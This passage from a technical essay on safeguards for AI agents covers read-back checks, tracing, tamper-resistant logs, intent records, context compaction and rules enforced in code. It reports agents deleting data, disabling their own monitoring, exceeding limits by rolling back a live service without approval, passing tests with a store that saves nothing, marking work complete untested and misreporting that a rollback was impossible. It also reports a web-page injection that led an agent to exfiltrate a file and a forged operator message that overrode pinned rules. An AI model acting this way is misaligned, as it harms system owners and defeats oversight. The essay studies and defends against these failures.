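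For a file move, the harness can check that the file is in its new place and that the total number of files in the two places hasn't changed. In the example, a check right after the first command would have ended the job with nothing lost. After one move, the agent could still have repaired the damage by renaming one file. Each later move destroyed another file, so a check after m moves would have found m − 1 files gone.

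The Gemini agent did read something back, but it listed the original folder, which is empty whether the moves worked or destroyed the files. A useful check looks for the state the write was supposed to create.

These checks belong in the harness because it can do a simple comparison without an extra model call. A task with 20 changes then needs 20 more reads, which add little compared with the model's own steps.

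A read-back is too late when an action does all its damage at once. After the PocketOS deletion, it would only have confirmed that the volume was gone. For such actions, the harness has to look up what an identifier refers to before it sends the call. Someone else may also change the same record between the write and the check. If the service numbers its versions, the harness can detect this by comparing the version it wrote with the one it reads.

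Even a correct read doesn't prove that the system works. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to speed up a key-value store, a simple database that saves a value under a name and returns it on request. The agent's version was six times as fast and passed every correctness test, but it stored nothing. The tests used predictable values, so the code could compute each one again when asked. A read-back with those values would have passed too, so the check needs values that the code can't predict.

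A state can also go wrong later. Krentsel and colleagues give the example of a graphics program that runs correctly until a driver update leaves it with too little memory. They argue that tests before release only approximate real conditions, so a team has to keep collecting evidence from the system in use and revise its tests to match.

An agent that is wrong about the state of a system is also a poor choice to repair it. Vanlightly would hesitate to let an agent in the Gemini agent's position attempt a repair, in case it did more damage. In the July 2025 Replit incident, the agent wrongly told its user, Jason Lemkin, that a rollback was impossible. Lemkin tried one anyway and recovered the data.

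### One trace of an agent's task

To see what an agent did, people need a record that connects its steps. *A^2E* (2026), a system for auditing agents, builds this record from spans. A span is one operation with a start time, an end time, a status and some context. Spans from the same run share an identifier, and each one except the topmost has a parent, the operation that led to it.

Suppose a customer-service agent must refund an $8 delivery fee. Its trace might look like this:

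| Span | Parent | Seconds | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Agent run | None | 0.0–9.0 | OK |
| 2. Model call | 1 | 0.0–2.0 | OK |
| 3. Tool call: look up the order | 1 | 2.0–2.3 | OK |
| 4. Model call | 1 | 2.3–4.8 | OK |
| 5. Tool call: refund the payment | 1 | 4.8–5.7 | OK |
| 6. Web request to the payment service | 5 | 4.9–5.6 | 200 (success) |
| 7. Model call: write the reply | 1 | 5.7–9.0 | OK |

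An engineer can see that the agent spent 7.8 of its 9 seconds waiting for the model and made exactly one change. If the payment service records its own steps under the same identifier, they appear below span 6.

Real traces are longer. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026), which uses traces to find faults in agent runs, reports that a typical run has tens to a few hundred spans, with 64 for one database assistant. Its traces also record the agent's identity, its uses of memory, the tasks it hands to other agents, and the decisions of guardrails, which are checks that allow or block a step. Without the guardrail spans, nobody could tell whether a check had approved an action or had never examined it.

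### OpenTelemetry's conventions for AI

A trace that crosses several programs is useful only if they all describe their steps in the same way. OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that standardizes how programs collect and send telemetry. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation, which hosts the project, declared it ready for widespread production use in May 2026 (*Cloud Native Computing Foundation Announces OpenTelemetry's Graduation*, 2026).

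OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI are a shared vocabulary of names and fields. *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* defines a span for each tool call, named "execute_tool" followed by the tool's name, with the type of error if the call failed. The companion page, *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, defines a span for running an agent, with fields for the agent's name, version, model and token counts. Programs connect spans from different services by passing the trace's identifier in a standard web header called traceparent.

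OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI are still unsettled. They have moved to a separate repository, according to the notice on *Generative AI semantic conventions*. *The Two-Ledger Model* (2026), a November paper on tracking what agents cost, lists their overall status as "Development", although they now also cover workflows and MCP calls. In the edition before the move, general fields such as the server's address were stable, but the AI-specific ones could still change. Under that edition, existing libraries also keep sending the older format until a user switches to the new one, so two tools in one company may use different names for the same thing.

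Writing the code that produces the spans for each agent framework also takes substantial engineering time. OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) describes a trial in which a team of agents does much of this work. A program called Weaver checks the resulting telemetry against the conventions, and engineers review both the plan and the code. The human review matters because if this code misses something, people won't see it when they monitor other agents.

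The standard doesn't help when programs don't pass the identifier on. Siddharth and colleagues built six cooperating agents. Five of them keep traces, each in its own log, so following one request means joining several logs by hand or with a program. They note that passing the identifier between agents would fix this.

A larger problem for anyone investigating a mistake is that the default trace omits tool inputs and results, as well as the model's instructions and messages. These fields are "opt-in" because they can be large and sensitive. If the agent in the example refunded $80 when it should have refunded $8, the default trace would look exactly like the table above. To show what the agent changed, a trace needs at least the inputs of calls that change something.

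### AgentSight and AgentTrace

Spans come from code inside the agent's own program, which may capture only part of what the agent does. If the agent runs a script, the trace can contain a single successful tool call even though the script started other programs and edited hundreds of files. The operating system can record all of those events, but not why they happened.

Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *AgentSight*, connect the two views from outside the agent. Their tool uses eBPF, a feature of Linux that lets small, checked programs run inside the kernel, the core of the operating system. One such program captures the text passing between the agent and its model at the point where the agent's machine encrypts or decrypts it. Another records system events, such as starting a program, opening a file or making a network connection. AgentSight then links the events to the model's text in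 three ways:

- It follows which process started which, so it can trace a command run by a script back to the agent.
- It looks for events within 100 to 500 milliseconds of a model reply.
- It searches for file names, web addresses and commands from the reply in the events that follow.

A second model reads the combined record and judges whether anything looks suspicious.

Zheng, Yu and colleagues measured the slowdown with Claude Code on three tasks, running each three times with AgentSight and three times without.

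| Task | Without AgentSight | With AgentSight | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding a code repository | 127.98 s | 132.33 s | 3.4% |
| Writing code | 22.54 s | 23.64 s | 4.9% |
| Compiling the repository | 92.40 s | 92.72 s | 0.4% |

The paper bases its claim of less than 3% overhead on the 2.9% average, but two of the three tasks were above that. Agents rarely take the same time twice, and the paper gives no spread for the three runs, so the difference of about one second on the coding task may be partly chance. The overhead is probably small, but this test can't measure it precisely.

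AgentSight's ability to detect problems is supported by three case studies. In one, hidden text on a web page led an agent that was building a program to send a system file to an outside server. AgentSight recorded 521 events and merged them into 37, which the second model rated as a likely attack. In another, an agent kept repeating a web search with the same invalid input, and the model identified the loop. In the third, AgentSight recorded 3,153 merged events from six agents working on one codebase, some of which were blocking each other by locking files. Three examples are too few to establish how many problems AgentSight would miss or how many false alarms it would raise. The second model also works in the background, so it may identify a problem only after the harm is done.

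AgentSight monitors only the machine where the agent runs. At PocketOS it could have recorded the curl command and the model output that produced it, but nothing that happened inside Railway. On 30 October, OpenTelemetry (2026) released the first stable version of a tool that also uses eBPF. The tool collects metrics and traces from running Linux programs without changes to their code, which makes it easier to monitor the services an agent affects.

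*AgentTrace* (AlSayyad, Huang and Pal, 2026) instead records from inside the agent's program. Its Python package wraps the agent's functions and keeps three kinds of log. The operational log holds function calls with their timing and results. The cognitive log holds prompts, replies and any reasoning the model wrote out, and the contextual log holds requests to databases, files and web services. All three share one format and one trace identifier, and the package can export them to OpenTelemetry.

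The paper reports no measurements. Its only support for "low overhead", which is a design goal, is that a successful call normally produces two events and that the package sends events in batches. AgentTrace records the model's written reasoning in more detail than a system log could, but that text may not reflect how the model reached its decision, as with the PocketOS agent's "confession". Because the package runs inside the agent's program, it can miss a command that starts other programs.

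### Failures that look like successes

Ordinary monitoring raises an alarm when requests fail or slow down. Steinder and Franke (2026) point out in *Towards an Agent Operating System* that, for an agent, an HTTP 200, a web service's success code, is no evidence of a correct result. The service handled the request, but the request itself may have been wrong. The $80 refund gets a 200, and so, in effect, did the deletion at PocketOS.

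*Agent System Operations* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how to run and maintain agents, describes whole tasks that fail without any visible error. A coding agent's build can finish normally and still produce a program with bugs. An agent investigating the cause of an outage can stop too early and give a shallow answer. Log monitoring misses these failures because it searches for unusual patterns, and these runs have none.

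Some failures do appear in the record, but far from their cause. Steinder and Franke describe a stale memory at step 3 that surfaces as a failure at step 18. For example, an agent reads a note at step 3 that names the main database server, but the company has since switched to another one. The next 14 steps succeed because they don't depend on the name. At step 18, the agent sends a change to the old server and gets an error. The trace marks step 18 in red, and an engineer who looks only there might blame the server.

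The engineer needs to know which earlier result supplied the server's name, and parent and child spans don't help much because steps 3 and 18 both sit directly under the agent's run. A harness can record where each value came from and when, much like the footprints that Mraz and colleagues propose for undoing dependent work. It could also reread any note older than a set age before making a change that relies on it, which would have caught the error at step 17. An agent that repairs cloud services faces the same problem with telemetry, because a misleading signal can lead it to investigate the wrong fault.

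A trace also isn't enough to judge a run. It may show that an agent changed 40 records, but a reviewer needs to know the goal to tell whether it should have changed only four. That goal has to come from an intent record or from the person who gave the task.

### Keeping records out of the agent's reach

An agent that can edit or switch off its own records can make them useless, even unintentionally. It might delete old logs to free disk space, or turn off a monitoring program that slows down its tests. In October 2026 OpenAI reported two cases in which its agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring, according to ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*. In OpenAI's July 2026 incident, the agents' actions went undetected for days. Records have to stay intact for at least that long to be useful to investigators.

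Steinder and Franke argue that the platform beneath an agent has to guarantee the agent's safety. The harness or operating system should therefore write the records and send them at once to a separate service, using a login that can add records but not change or delete them. The agent should have no login for that service.

AgentTrace's logs are "append-only", so the program adds lines and never rewrites them, but an agent that can change the disk can still delete the log file. Zheng, Yu and colleagues describe the points where AgentSight monitors the agent as tamper-proof, and an agent can't open a file without going through the kernel. But the recording program runs on the same machine as the agent, so the claim holds only if the agent has no administrator rights there.

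A chain of fingerprints makes later changes detectable. Let H be a function that turns any text into a short fingerprint, such that nobody can practically find a different text with the same one. Each record r(i) gets the fingerprint

h(i) = H(h(i − 1), r(i))

Changing an old record changes its fingerprint and every later one in the chain. Somebody with full access could recompute the whole chain, so a copy of the latest fingerprint has to be kept somewhere else. The chain doesn't reveal that recording has stopped, so the receiving service should raise an alarm when an active agent stops sending records.

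A harness also needs a rule for when logging fails. In AgentTrace, a logging failure never blocks the agent, which suits a research tool or an agent that only reads. For changes to a live system, the harness should save the record first and run the call only after the logging service confirms it. Vanlightly recommends journals of this kind, borrowed from databases, because they allow an undo or at least show people what to repair by hand. With this rule, an outage of the logging service also stops the agents from making changes.

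### Volume, secrets and unread records

Basic records take little storage. A company that runs 10,000 agent tasks a day, with 64 spans per task and about a kilobyte per span, stores 0.64 gigabytes a day. Storing the content of model calls takes much more, because every call includes the growing history. At the earlier figures of 20,000 tokens to start with and 2,000 more per step, a task with 30 calls sends 1.47 million tokens. At roughly four bytes per token, storing every input in full would take 59 gigabytes a day. Storing only what is new at each step would take about 3 gigabytes a day and lose nothing, as long as the harness also records when it shortens the history.

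Companies often save money by keeping only a random sample of traces. If they keep 1%, the trace of a single harmful run is missing 99% of the time. It is safer to keep every call that changes something and sample only the reads. Siddharth and colleagues built an agent that recommends policies for pruning traces and applies them if the user approves. That approval is worth keeping because an agent that chooses which traces to discard may discard evidence about other agents or itself.

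Keeping secrets out of the logs is harder. The curl command at PocketOS needed a token, so a complete log of the command could have given anyone with access to the logs a working key to the company's whole account. AgentSight captures decrypted conversations with the model, including any passwords and customer data in them. A harness can replace known tokens with a label before it saves a record, but it can't recognize every secret.

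OpenTelemetry recommends recording no content by default. For live systems that need the content, it recommends storing it separately, with its own access rules, and putting only a reference in the trace. Most engineers can then see that a refund happened and how long it took, while a few can open the details. The amount of a refund or the identifier of a deleted disk is rarely secret, so a company could record such fields in the trace and keep the rest in the restricted store.

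People will read very few of these records. At 10,000 runs a day, a program or a second model has to pick out the bad ones, which is difficult when they are rare. Suppose one run a day is harmful, and a detector catches 90% of harmful runs and wrongly flags 1% of the others. It would raise about 100 false alarms a day, and fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be real. The people checking them would probably soon stop looking closely, as Claude Code's testers did after many permission prompts.

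Alarms triggered by specific facts, such as a failed read-back, an unexpected deletion or an agent whose records have stopped arriving, produce less noise than alarms triggered by a general judgement that a run looks odd. These events are uncommon, and each gives the reader something definite to check. The other records can go unread until something breaks and people need to find out which changes to reverse.

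## Keeping goals and limits across sessions

In *Agents Are Not Just a Model Problem. They Are an Execution Problem*, Dai describes an agent moving a database to a new server. In steps 1 to 5 it works out which tables depend on which. In steps 6 to 10 it copies the data and checks the copies. In steps 11 and 12 it empties the old tables and changes the DNS record that tells other programs which server to contact, so live traffic reaches the new server. At step 13, two hours into the job, an API refuses a request because the agent has sent too many, and the agent crashes.

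A successor that starts again at step 1 would treat the old server as the source and find its tables empty. It might copy those empty tables over the full ones. Restoring the first agent from a checkpoint wouldn't solve this, because the servers wouldn't return to their earlier state. The successor needs information that it can't get by looking at the servers.

| What the successor must know | Why looking isn't enough |
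|---|---|
| The first agent emptied the old tables on purpose | An accident would look the same |
| The new server holds the only current data | The DNS record shows where traffic goes, not whether the switch is final |
| Which request failed at step 13, and with what reply | A refused request may leave no trace on the server |
| What the owner has forbidden, and which approvals the first agent has used | The servers don't store this |

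### Why agents forget

A model keeps nothing between calls, so the harness has to send everything the model needs each time. The context window, the most text a model can take in one call, is a million tokens for Claude Fable 5, according to *Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026). Models also reason less well as their input grows, so Anthropic advises developers to use the smallest set of useful tokens.

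A new session starts with an empty history, and the model sees only the instructions, files and notes that the harness loads. Within one long session the history eventually gets too big, and the harness compacts it. Developers haven't settled on one way to do this. Rombaut (2026), in *Inside the Scaffold*, found seven strategies in the source code of 13 open-source coding agents. These are some common methods:

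| Method | What the harness does | What the model can lose |
|---|---|---|
| Summary | Asks a model to summarize the history, then continues from the summary | Anything the summary omits |
| Recent messages only | Drops the oldest messages | Instructions from the start of the task |
| Clearing tool results | Replaces old results with a placeholder | Details it would have to look up again |
| Summary plus archive | Also saves the full history to a file | Anything it doesn't think to look up |
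| Context reset | Starts a new session with a written handoff | Anything the handoff omits |

The harness usually keeps the full history on disk, but making a fresh summary from it for every request would be slow and expensive. Tirmazi and colleagues calculate that, at Claude Fable 5's prices, turning 800,000 tokens into a 100,000-token summary costs $13 and takes about 26 minutes. Agents therefore reuse the existing summary, and the next compaction summarizes it together with whatever has happened since. Once a summary omits a rule, that rule stays out of the model's input unless something puts it back.

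The harness also has to compact before anyone knows what the agent will need next. Tirmazi and colleagues gave Anthropic's compaction service 15,000 items and told it that it would later be asked only whether a given item was on the list. The answers were barely better than guesses. Few agents need to remember 15,000 arbitrary items, but the test shows that a model can lose information even when told exactly what to keep.

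Compaction also seems to explain why an agent began deleting a safety researcher's inbox. The researcher, Summer Yue, had asked the agent to suggest emails to archive or delete and to do nothing until told (quoted in Willison, 2026). This had worked on a small test inbox. Yue's real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and by Yue's account the agent lost the instruction as a result.

### Three studies of what compaction drops

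In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) tested whether agents still follow a company's rules after compaction. In each simulated session, the agent received a rule, such as never emailing anyone outside the company, then did unrelated work, and finally got a request to do something that would break the rule. A program checked the agent's tool call for the forbidden effect. Chen ran 1,323 sessions with seven models and nine rules.

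| Condition | Sessions that broke the rule |
|---|---|
| No rule given | 47% |
| Rule in the full history | 0% |
| After compaction | 30% |
| After compaction, with the rule put back word for word | 0% |

On these tasks, compaction undid nearly two thirds of the rule's effect. According to the model that judged this, agents never broke a rule that survived in the summary but broke 38% of the rules that didn't. In a separate test, one model followed the rule throughout a long, uncompacted history, so length alone wasn't the cause.

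Violations rose by 50 percentage points for rules specific to one company, such as a spending limit or a required language, but by only 6 points for general safety norms, such as not disclosing a customer's social security number. Models learn the general norms in training and tend to follow them without a reminder.

Chen also had one model write the summary and another act on it. With summaries by GLM-5.1, agents broke the rules in 7% to 13% of runs, whichever of three models was acting. With summaries by DeepSeek-V4, they did so in 33% to 93%. The model writing the summary matters as much as the one doing the work, so a team that uses a cheaper model for summaries to save money may see more broken rules. Chen forced the summaries to be very short, though, and allowing 300 words instead of 15 raised the share of rules that survived from 23% to 88%. Agents with longer summaries should therefore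 do better than the headline figure.

Chen measured both the loss of rules and its consequences, while Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Boundary*, removed the rules themselves to study only the consequences. They tested five models in a simulation where the agent had a legitimate task and always had a permitted way to do it. They varied whether the summary omitted the limits, whether a forbidden action was technically possible, and whether the task was urgent. In the main experiment, which had 1,200 runs in six domains, the results were:

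| | Forbidden action impossible | Forbidden action possible |
|---|---|---|
| Limits kept | 0% | 9% |
| Limits omitted | 0% | 55% |

Urgency made a smaller difference, raising the violation rate from 49% to 61% when the limits were missing and the forbidden action was possible.

In ten further domains, agents committed violations in 62% of runs when the limits were omitted and in none when the limits were restored with everything else unchanged. To separate the effect of compaction from that of losing the limits, Ying and colleagues compared the full history, a summary that kept the limits, and a summary that omitted them in four of these domains, with 100 runs per condition. Agents committed no violations with the full history or the complete summary, but did so in 87% of runs with the incomplete one. In one domain, the agent was supposed to prepare a rollback of a live service and wait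 for the release owner's approval. The incomplete summary kept the goal and the target version but left out the approval requirement, and the agent carried out the rollback in all 25 runs.

The 87% overstates the typical danger because Ying and colleagues chose the four of the ten domains with the most violations. The 62% is a fairer figure for what happens when the limits are missing, the forbidden action is available and the task is urgent. Neither figure measures how often summaries omit limits in practice.

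Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues come closest to answering that in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026). They ran agents on three benchmarks of long tasks, such as rebuilding a program from its documentation, and forced compaction at different points. Scores barely changed for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, the two models with million-token windows that compacted often enough to test. GPT-5.3-Codex, which has a smaller window, scored 0.38 instead of about 0.60 on one benchmark when compaction came early.

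The agents' summaries still omitted rules. One benchmark's instructions included three rules against cheating, such as not downloading the original program's source code. The prompt for writing the summaries asked for constraints that should persist, but the first summary omitted 0.9 of the three rules on average, and the tenth omitted 1.9. GPT-5.3-Codex omitted an average of 2.7 rules per summary, and Claude Opus 4.6 omitted 0.5.

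Salle and colleagues also examined 44 real coding sessions in which users gave a total of 269 instructions before compaction. The summaries omitted 6.2% of the instructions about what to build, 35.9% of those about how to work, and 36.8% of those about what to leave alone.

### How the results fit together

Task scores can stay the same while rules disappear because task details and rules are stored in different places. If a summary omits a feature that the agent has already built, the agent can find it in the code. Norms against disclosing private data are part of the model's training. But a user's instruction not to touch the billing database may exist only in the conversation, so the agent can't recover it once a summary leaves it out. A benchmark that scores only the finished program won't detect that loss.

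The chance that a lost rule leads to a violation can be written as

P(violation) = P(rule lost) × P(opportunity) × P(agent takes it)

where each probability assumes that the events before it have happened. In the real coding sessions, summaries lost about 37% of instructions on what to leave alone. Ying and colleagues' agents crossed a missing limit in 62% of runs when they had the opportunity. If an opportunity came up in one session in 20, violations would occur in about 0.37 × 0.05 × 0.62, or 1.1%, of the compacted sessions with such a rule. That is 11 a day for a company with 1,000 such sessions daily. The figures come from different models and tasks, so this gives only a rough idea of scale, but it explains how compaction can look harmless in most sessions and still cause regular trouble.

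Agents sometimes break rules that are still in their input. In Ying and colleagues' main experiment, agents with their limits intact broke them in 9% of the runs where they could. In Salle and colleagues' runs, cheating began before the first compaction, when the rules were still in the input, so losing the rules can't have caused it.

These models are older than the strongest ones now in use, and the large gap between GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6 suggests that better models may write better summaries. Larger context windows also postpone compaction. Neither improvement helps the migration agent's successor, because it starts with no history.

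### What an intent record contains

An intent record keeps what the agent needs to know outside its conversation. For the migration, it might look like this at the moment of the crash, with invented details:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Goal | Serve all orders from db-new, with none lost |
| Scope | db-old, db-new, and the DNS record "orders-db" |
| Forbidden | Deleting a server or backup, changing the billing database, emailing customers |
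| Assumptions | No program has written to db-old since 13:40 (checked 14:08). The 13:45 backup can be restored (tested 13:58) |
| Effects in place | 4,218,330 orders copied to db-new (counts matched 14:05). Tables on db-old emptied 14:10. DNS record switched to db-new 14:12 |
| Effects pending | Step 13, turning on nightly backups for db-new. Sent 14:15 with key "mig-13", refused by a rate limit, not done |
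| Approvals | Emptying db-old: given 14:07, used 14:10 |
| Allowance | 6 of 20 changes left, 2 of 3 attempts at step 13 left |
| Evidence of completion | A test order appears on db-new, a nightly backup of db-new can be restored, and db-old receives no requests for 24 hours |

A successor agent can read this record in a few seconds. It won't copy the empty tables, because the record shows that the first agent emptied them after copying their contents. The record also shows that only step 13 and the final checks remain.

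Different parts of the record should have different authors. A person, or a planning step that a person approves, should set the goal, scope, forbidden actions and the evidence required to show completion. The harness should fill in the effects, approvals and allowance from its own log. The model can propose assumptions and notes, each marked with the time it was last checked.

AI Engineer's *Harness engineering* explains that a saved conversation is not enough on its own, because it can include everything the model wrote but omit a request that the harness sent and is still waiting on. A list of requests is also incomplete, because it doesn't include the reasons for them.

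The count of changes made so far has to survive a restart. If each new agent started from zero, one crash would raise the effective limit from 20 changes to 40, and a step that always crashed the agent could be retried indefinitely.

### Resuming after a crash

Dai recommends keeping an effect log, a record of every call and its result, as the recovery system RAC does. How a successor should handle an earlier call depends on the kind of call.

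| Earlier call | What the successor does |
|---|---|
| Reading data | Reads it again |
| A write that the service recognizes by its key | Sends it again with the same key if the outcome is unknown |
| An irreversible write, such as emptying a table | Never repeats it, and takes the recorded result as fact |
| A write that depended on an earlier reading, such as switching the DNS record | Uses the saved reading to understand why the first agent acted |

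Dai considers the calls in the last row the most dangerous. Suppose the instruction was to move traffic to the other server. The first agent read the DNS record, found the old server, and switched to the new one. A successor that follows the same instruction will find the new server in the record and send traffic back to the old one, which has the empty tables.

With an intent record and an effect log, the successor can resume in this order:

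1. The harness makes sure that the first agent can no longer act.
2. It gives the successor the intent record and the log.
3. The successor or the harness checks the recorded effects and assumptions against the live system, because someone may have changed it since the crash.
4. They settle every pending effect, by looking it up or by resending it with the original key.
5. The successor plans the remaining steps from the current state.

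The harness needs to do the first step because a crashed agent and a disconnected one look the same from outside. If the original is still running, two agents may work on the same migration. AI Engineer describes a remedy called fencing, in which each new owner of a task gets a higher number. If the first agent had number 7 and its successor has 8, the task's record rejects any later result from number 7. An outside service won't reject the first agent's requests unless it also checks the numbers, so the harness should cancel that agent's credentials too.

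A log can't remove all uncertainty. If the harness crashes after a service acts but before saving the reply, the successor has to find out whether the action took effect, as with any lost reply.

### Feature lists and progress files

Anthropic has tried simpler records on long coding tasks, as described in *Effective harnesses for long-running agents*. The first session prepares the project by turning a short request into a list of features and setting up a progress file and a Git history. Each later session reads these records, works on one feature, tests it, commits the code to Git and updates the progress file.

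ZenML's *Long-Running Agent Harness for Multi-Context Software Development* (2025) describes a project whose list had more than 200 features, all marked as failing at the start. The list gave the agent in every session a definition of "finished" that it hadn't chosen itself. Without it, an agent starting a new session might see a working page or two and declare the project complete. In each new session, the agent also starts the application and runs a basic test before changing anything, so it notices if the previous session left the application broken.

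Progress files should also record each approach that failed and why, because a new session may otherwise try it again. Anthropic recommends this from another project, in which Claude wrote scientific software over many sessions. The harness's limit on attempts at a goal has a similar purpose, but the note also helps the agent choose a better approach.

These files cover only part of what an agent needs on a live system. They work well for recording what to build and what remains, which Salle and colleagues found agents could usually recover anyway. A feature list doesn't include which database the agent must leave alone or whether a payment is still pending.

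Some of these aids may also become unnecessary. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish work too early when it neared what it took to be its context limit. Compaction didn't solve this, so the harness cleared the context and gave a new agent a structured handoff. Claude Opus 4.5 largely didn't do this, so Anthropic dropped the resets. With Opus 4.6, Anthropic also stopped dividing the work into stages. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* argues that harnesses contain assumptions about what models can't do, and that these assumptions go out of date.

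That argument applies to aids that help a model stay organized. A better model may not need its work divided into small stages, but it must still be told that an owner has forbidden changes to the billing database.

### Declaring the target state

Infrastructure tools have long kept one kind of intent in files. Terraform creates and changes cloud resources, and Kubernetes runs programs across many machines. With both, an engineer describes the state the system should be in, and the tool compares this with the actual state and makes the changes needed to match it.

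Giving an agent a target state makes it much easier to resume after a crash. Suppose a web service should have three copies and has two. An agent told to "start another copy" might do so, crash before saving the result, and start a fourth copy after a restart. With a target of three copies, the tool counts three after the restart and does nothing, however many times it runs. The restarted agent doesn't need to know who started the copies.

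A target state has to remain correct throughout the job. In the migration, "db-new has the same rows as db-old" is a sensible target at step 10, but after step 11 empties the old tables, a tool enforcing it would delete every order on db-new. "db-new has all the orders in the 13:45 backup, plus any newer ones" is safe both before and after step 11.

These tools can also undo good work. If an engineer doubles a service's capacity by hand during an emergency, a tool enforcing the old target may cut it back. In Terraform, removing a resource from the file normally causes the next run to destroy the real resource, so an agent tidying up the file could delete a database without running a delete command. Terraform shows the planned changes first, so a harness can reject any plan that destroys something. An engineer can also mark a resource as protected from destruction, but the mark is part of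 the resource's entry in the file, so removing the entry also removes the protection.

Finally, a target state describes only where the system should end up. Limits on how the agent gets there, such as not emailing customers or needing someone's approval for the switch, have to be recorded separately.

### Limits in code outside the conversation

The simplest way to protect a written rule is to keep it out of compaction and add it back word for word afterwards. Chen calls this constraint pinning. It reduced violations from 30% to zero and added about 47 tokens per rule. Agents with pinned rules still completed 99% of permitted actions, compared with 90% when the rule was somewhere in the full history.

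The pinned rule is still only text that the model may fail to act on. *SafeHarness* (Xu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) suggests how much that can matter. In the study, a language model controlled a simulated robot arm that had to move objects without touching an obstacle, such as a wine bottle beside the target. The researchers ran 32 tasks ten times each with GPT-6 Astra. One version had the rule only in its prompt. The other had the same model, skills and prompt, plus a harness that checked each planned movement.

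| | Rule in the prompt only | Harness checks each movement |
|---|---|---|
| Avoided the obstacle | 34.4% | 91.9% |
| Completed the task | 50.0% | 81.2% |
| Did both | 18.8% | 78.1% |

Without the harness, the agent often mentioned the obstacle in its reasoning and then planned a path straight through it. With the harness, a program stores the obstacle's position outside the conversation and checks the agent's proposed route against it. If the robot's gripper would pass within 12 centimetres of the obstacle, or less than 5 centimetres above it, the program rejects the route and the agent has to plan another. The harness also chooses a safer angle for gripping or releasing an object next to an obstacle.

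A newer model didn't solve the problem. With the rule only in the prompt, GPT-5.5 avoided the obstacle in 43.8% of runs, and the newer GPT-6 Astra avoided it less often.

The agent in Xu and colleagues' study failed at planning, and part of the improvement came from better planning tools. The study doesn't show that the agent forgot the rule, because the length of the conversation didn't vary. Distances are also easier to measure than the effects of a command on a cloud service. But the check works whether the model has forgotten, ignored or misunderstood the rule, so it is useful for live systems too.

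A limit belongs in code if a program can test it using only the proposed call and stored facts, but it has to stay as text if testing it takes judgement.

| Limit | Where to enforce it |
|---|---|
| Work only in staging | A token that doesn't work in production |
| Make at most 20 changes | A counter that the harness keeps across restarts |
| Don't email customers | No access to the email tool |
| Wait for approval before switching traffic | A check that matches the call to an unused approval |
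| Stop when told to | A switch that blocks all further calls, whatever the model writes |
| Don't disrupt customers more than necessary | Pinned text, with a person or second model reviewing risky steps |

Yue needed the switch in the fifth row. The agent received messages telling it to stop, but the model processed them only as more text.

Rules in code can fail too, by missing a dangerous command or by being so strict that the agent can't do its job. The model should therefore also get the rules as text, so that it can plan within them instead of repeatedly running into them.

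### Stale, altered and unread records

An intent record can become outdated. If another team moves the billing database after the agent records its address, the agent may protect the wrong database. The migration record therefore lists a time beside each assumption, so the harness can tell which ones to recheck before a change. Evidence that a task is complete can also become outdated. AI Engineer recommends tying each successful check to the exact version it examined, since a test of yesterday's code doesn't show that today's code works.

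Agents can also change their own records, with or without harmful intent. An agent told to finish might mark a feature as working without testing it, or delete a requirement it can't meet. Anthropic keeps its feature lists in JSON, a strict data format, because Claude is less likely to alter those files than ordinary text. That reduces the problem but doesn't prevent it (AI Engineer, 2026). It is safer to store the goal and limits where the agent can't write, and to have the harness run the test itself before marking a feature complete. The test has to pass explicitly, because in some setups a test that crashes doesn't block completion.

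Someone else can try to override the recorded limits without editing the record. In one of Chen's tests, violations rose from 0% to 17% when the conversation included a forged operator message purporting to replace the pinned rules. Adding a note that the conversation couldn't change the rules lowered this only to 10%. A model can't reliably tell a real operator's message from a forged one when both arrive as text, so changes to the limits should come through a separate channel that the harness verifies.

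A correct, unaltered record is useless if the next session doesn't read it. In *My design record ruled out agent-to-agent messaging*, a developer describes using separate agent sessions for an employer, advisory clients and personal projects, and another session that combines their reports into a daily brief. While designing this, the developer found that a message reaches another session only if that session is already open and someone is attending to it, so the design record ruled out messages and required the sessions to exchange files.

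Six days later, a new session built the feature using messages. It had the goal and the tools but not the earlier finding, and its plan looked reasonable. The first message went to a session that had stopped listening two hours earlier, yet the sending tool reported success. Two days later, there was no session to send to. The work still reached the developer both times because the developer had opened the other contexts by hand and their sessions had written files.

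The developer explains that a design record reads like advice and that no step in the building process requires reading it. The fix was to put the rule and a record of the two failed attempts in the document that defines how the sessions work together. The session that writes the daily brief also has a list of every context that should send it a file, so a missing file is noticeable.

That makes the rule harder to overlook, but a session could still skip the document. At OpenAI, a team that used Codex to write an internal product put recurring review comments into the project's repository, where a failing test could point the agent to the rule it had broken. According to AI Engineer, a team that wants to block a change, not just comment on it, has to require the test to pass before merging. A test that rejected any new code using the messaging tool would have stopped the developer's second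 session even if it hadn't read the design record.

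## The four safeguards together in agents that repair cloud services

When an online service fails, the on-call engineer has to find the fault and restore the service. This is part of site reliability engineering (SRE), the job of keeping online services running, and several companies now sell agents for it. Such an agent needs all four safeguards. It changes a live system that is already broken, and its first repair often fails, so it must be able to undo a repair and to stop trying at some point. It works from alerts and logs that may point to the wrong component. It must also still follow the owner's limits, such as leaving a certain database alone, on its fifth attempt.

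### A repair as a transaction

The most complete design comes from Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, a system of four agents for services that run on Kubernetes. A detection agent notices the failure, and a diagnosis agent looks for the cause. Both can only read. A mitigation agent makes changes to stop the harm to users, and an undo agent reverses them. An ordinary program decides which agent runs next. Each repair goes through these steps:

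1. The harness gives one agent the sole right to make changes and records the starting state as a checkpoint.
2. The mitigation agent runs a plan of at most 20 commands. For each change, the harness puts the affected object's earlier state on a stack.
3. The harness measures how badly the service is doing.
4. If the plan has made things worse, the undo agent takes the entries off the stack, newest first, and restores each object. Otherwise the changes stay.
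5. If the service is still broken, the mitigation agent reviews the failed attempt and tries another plan, with at most nine retries.

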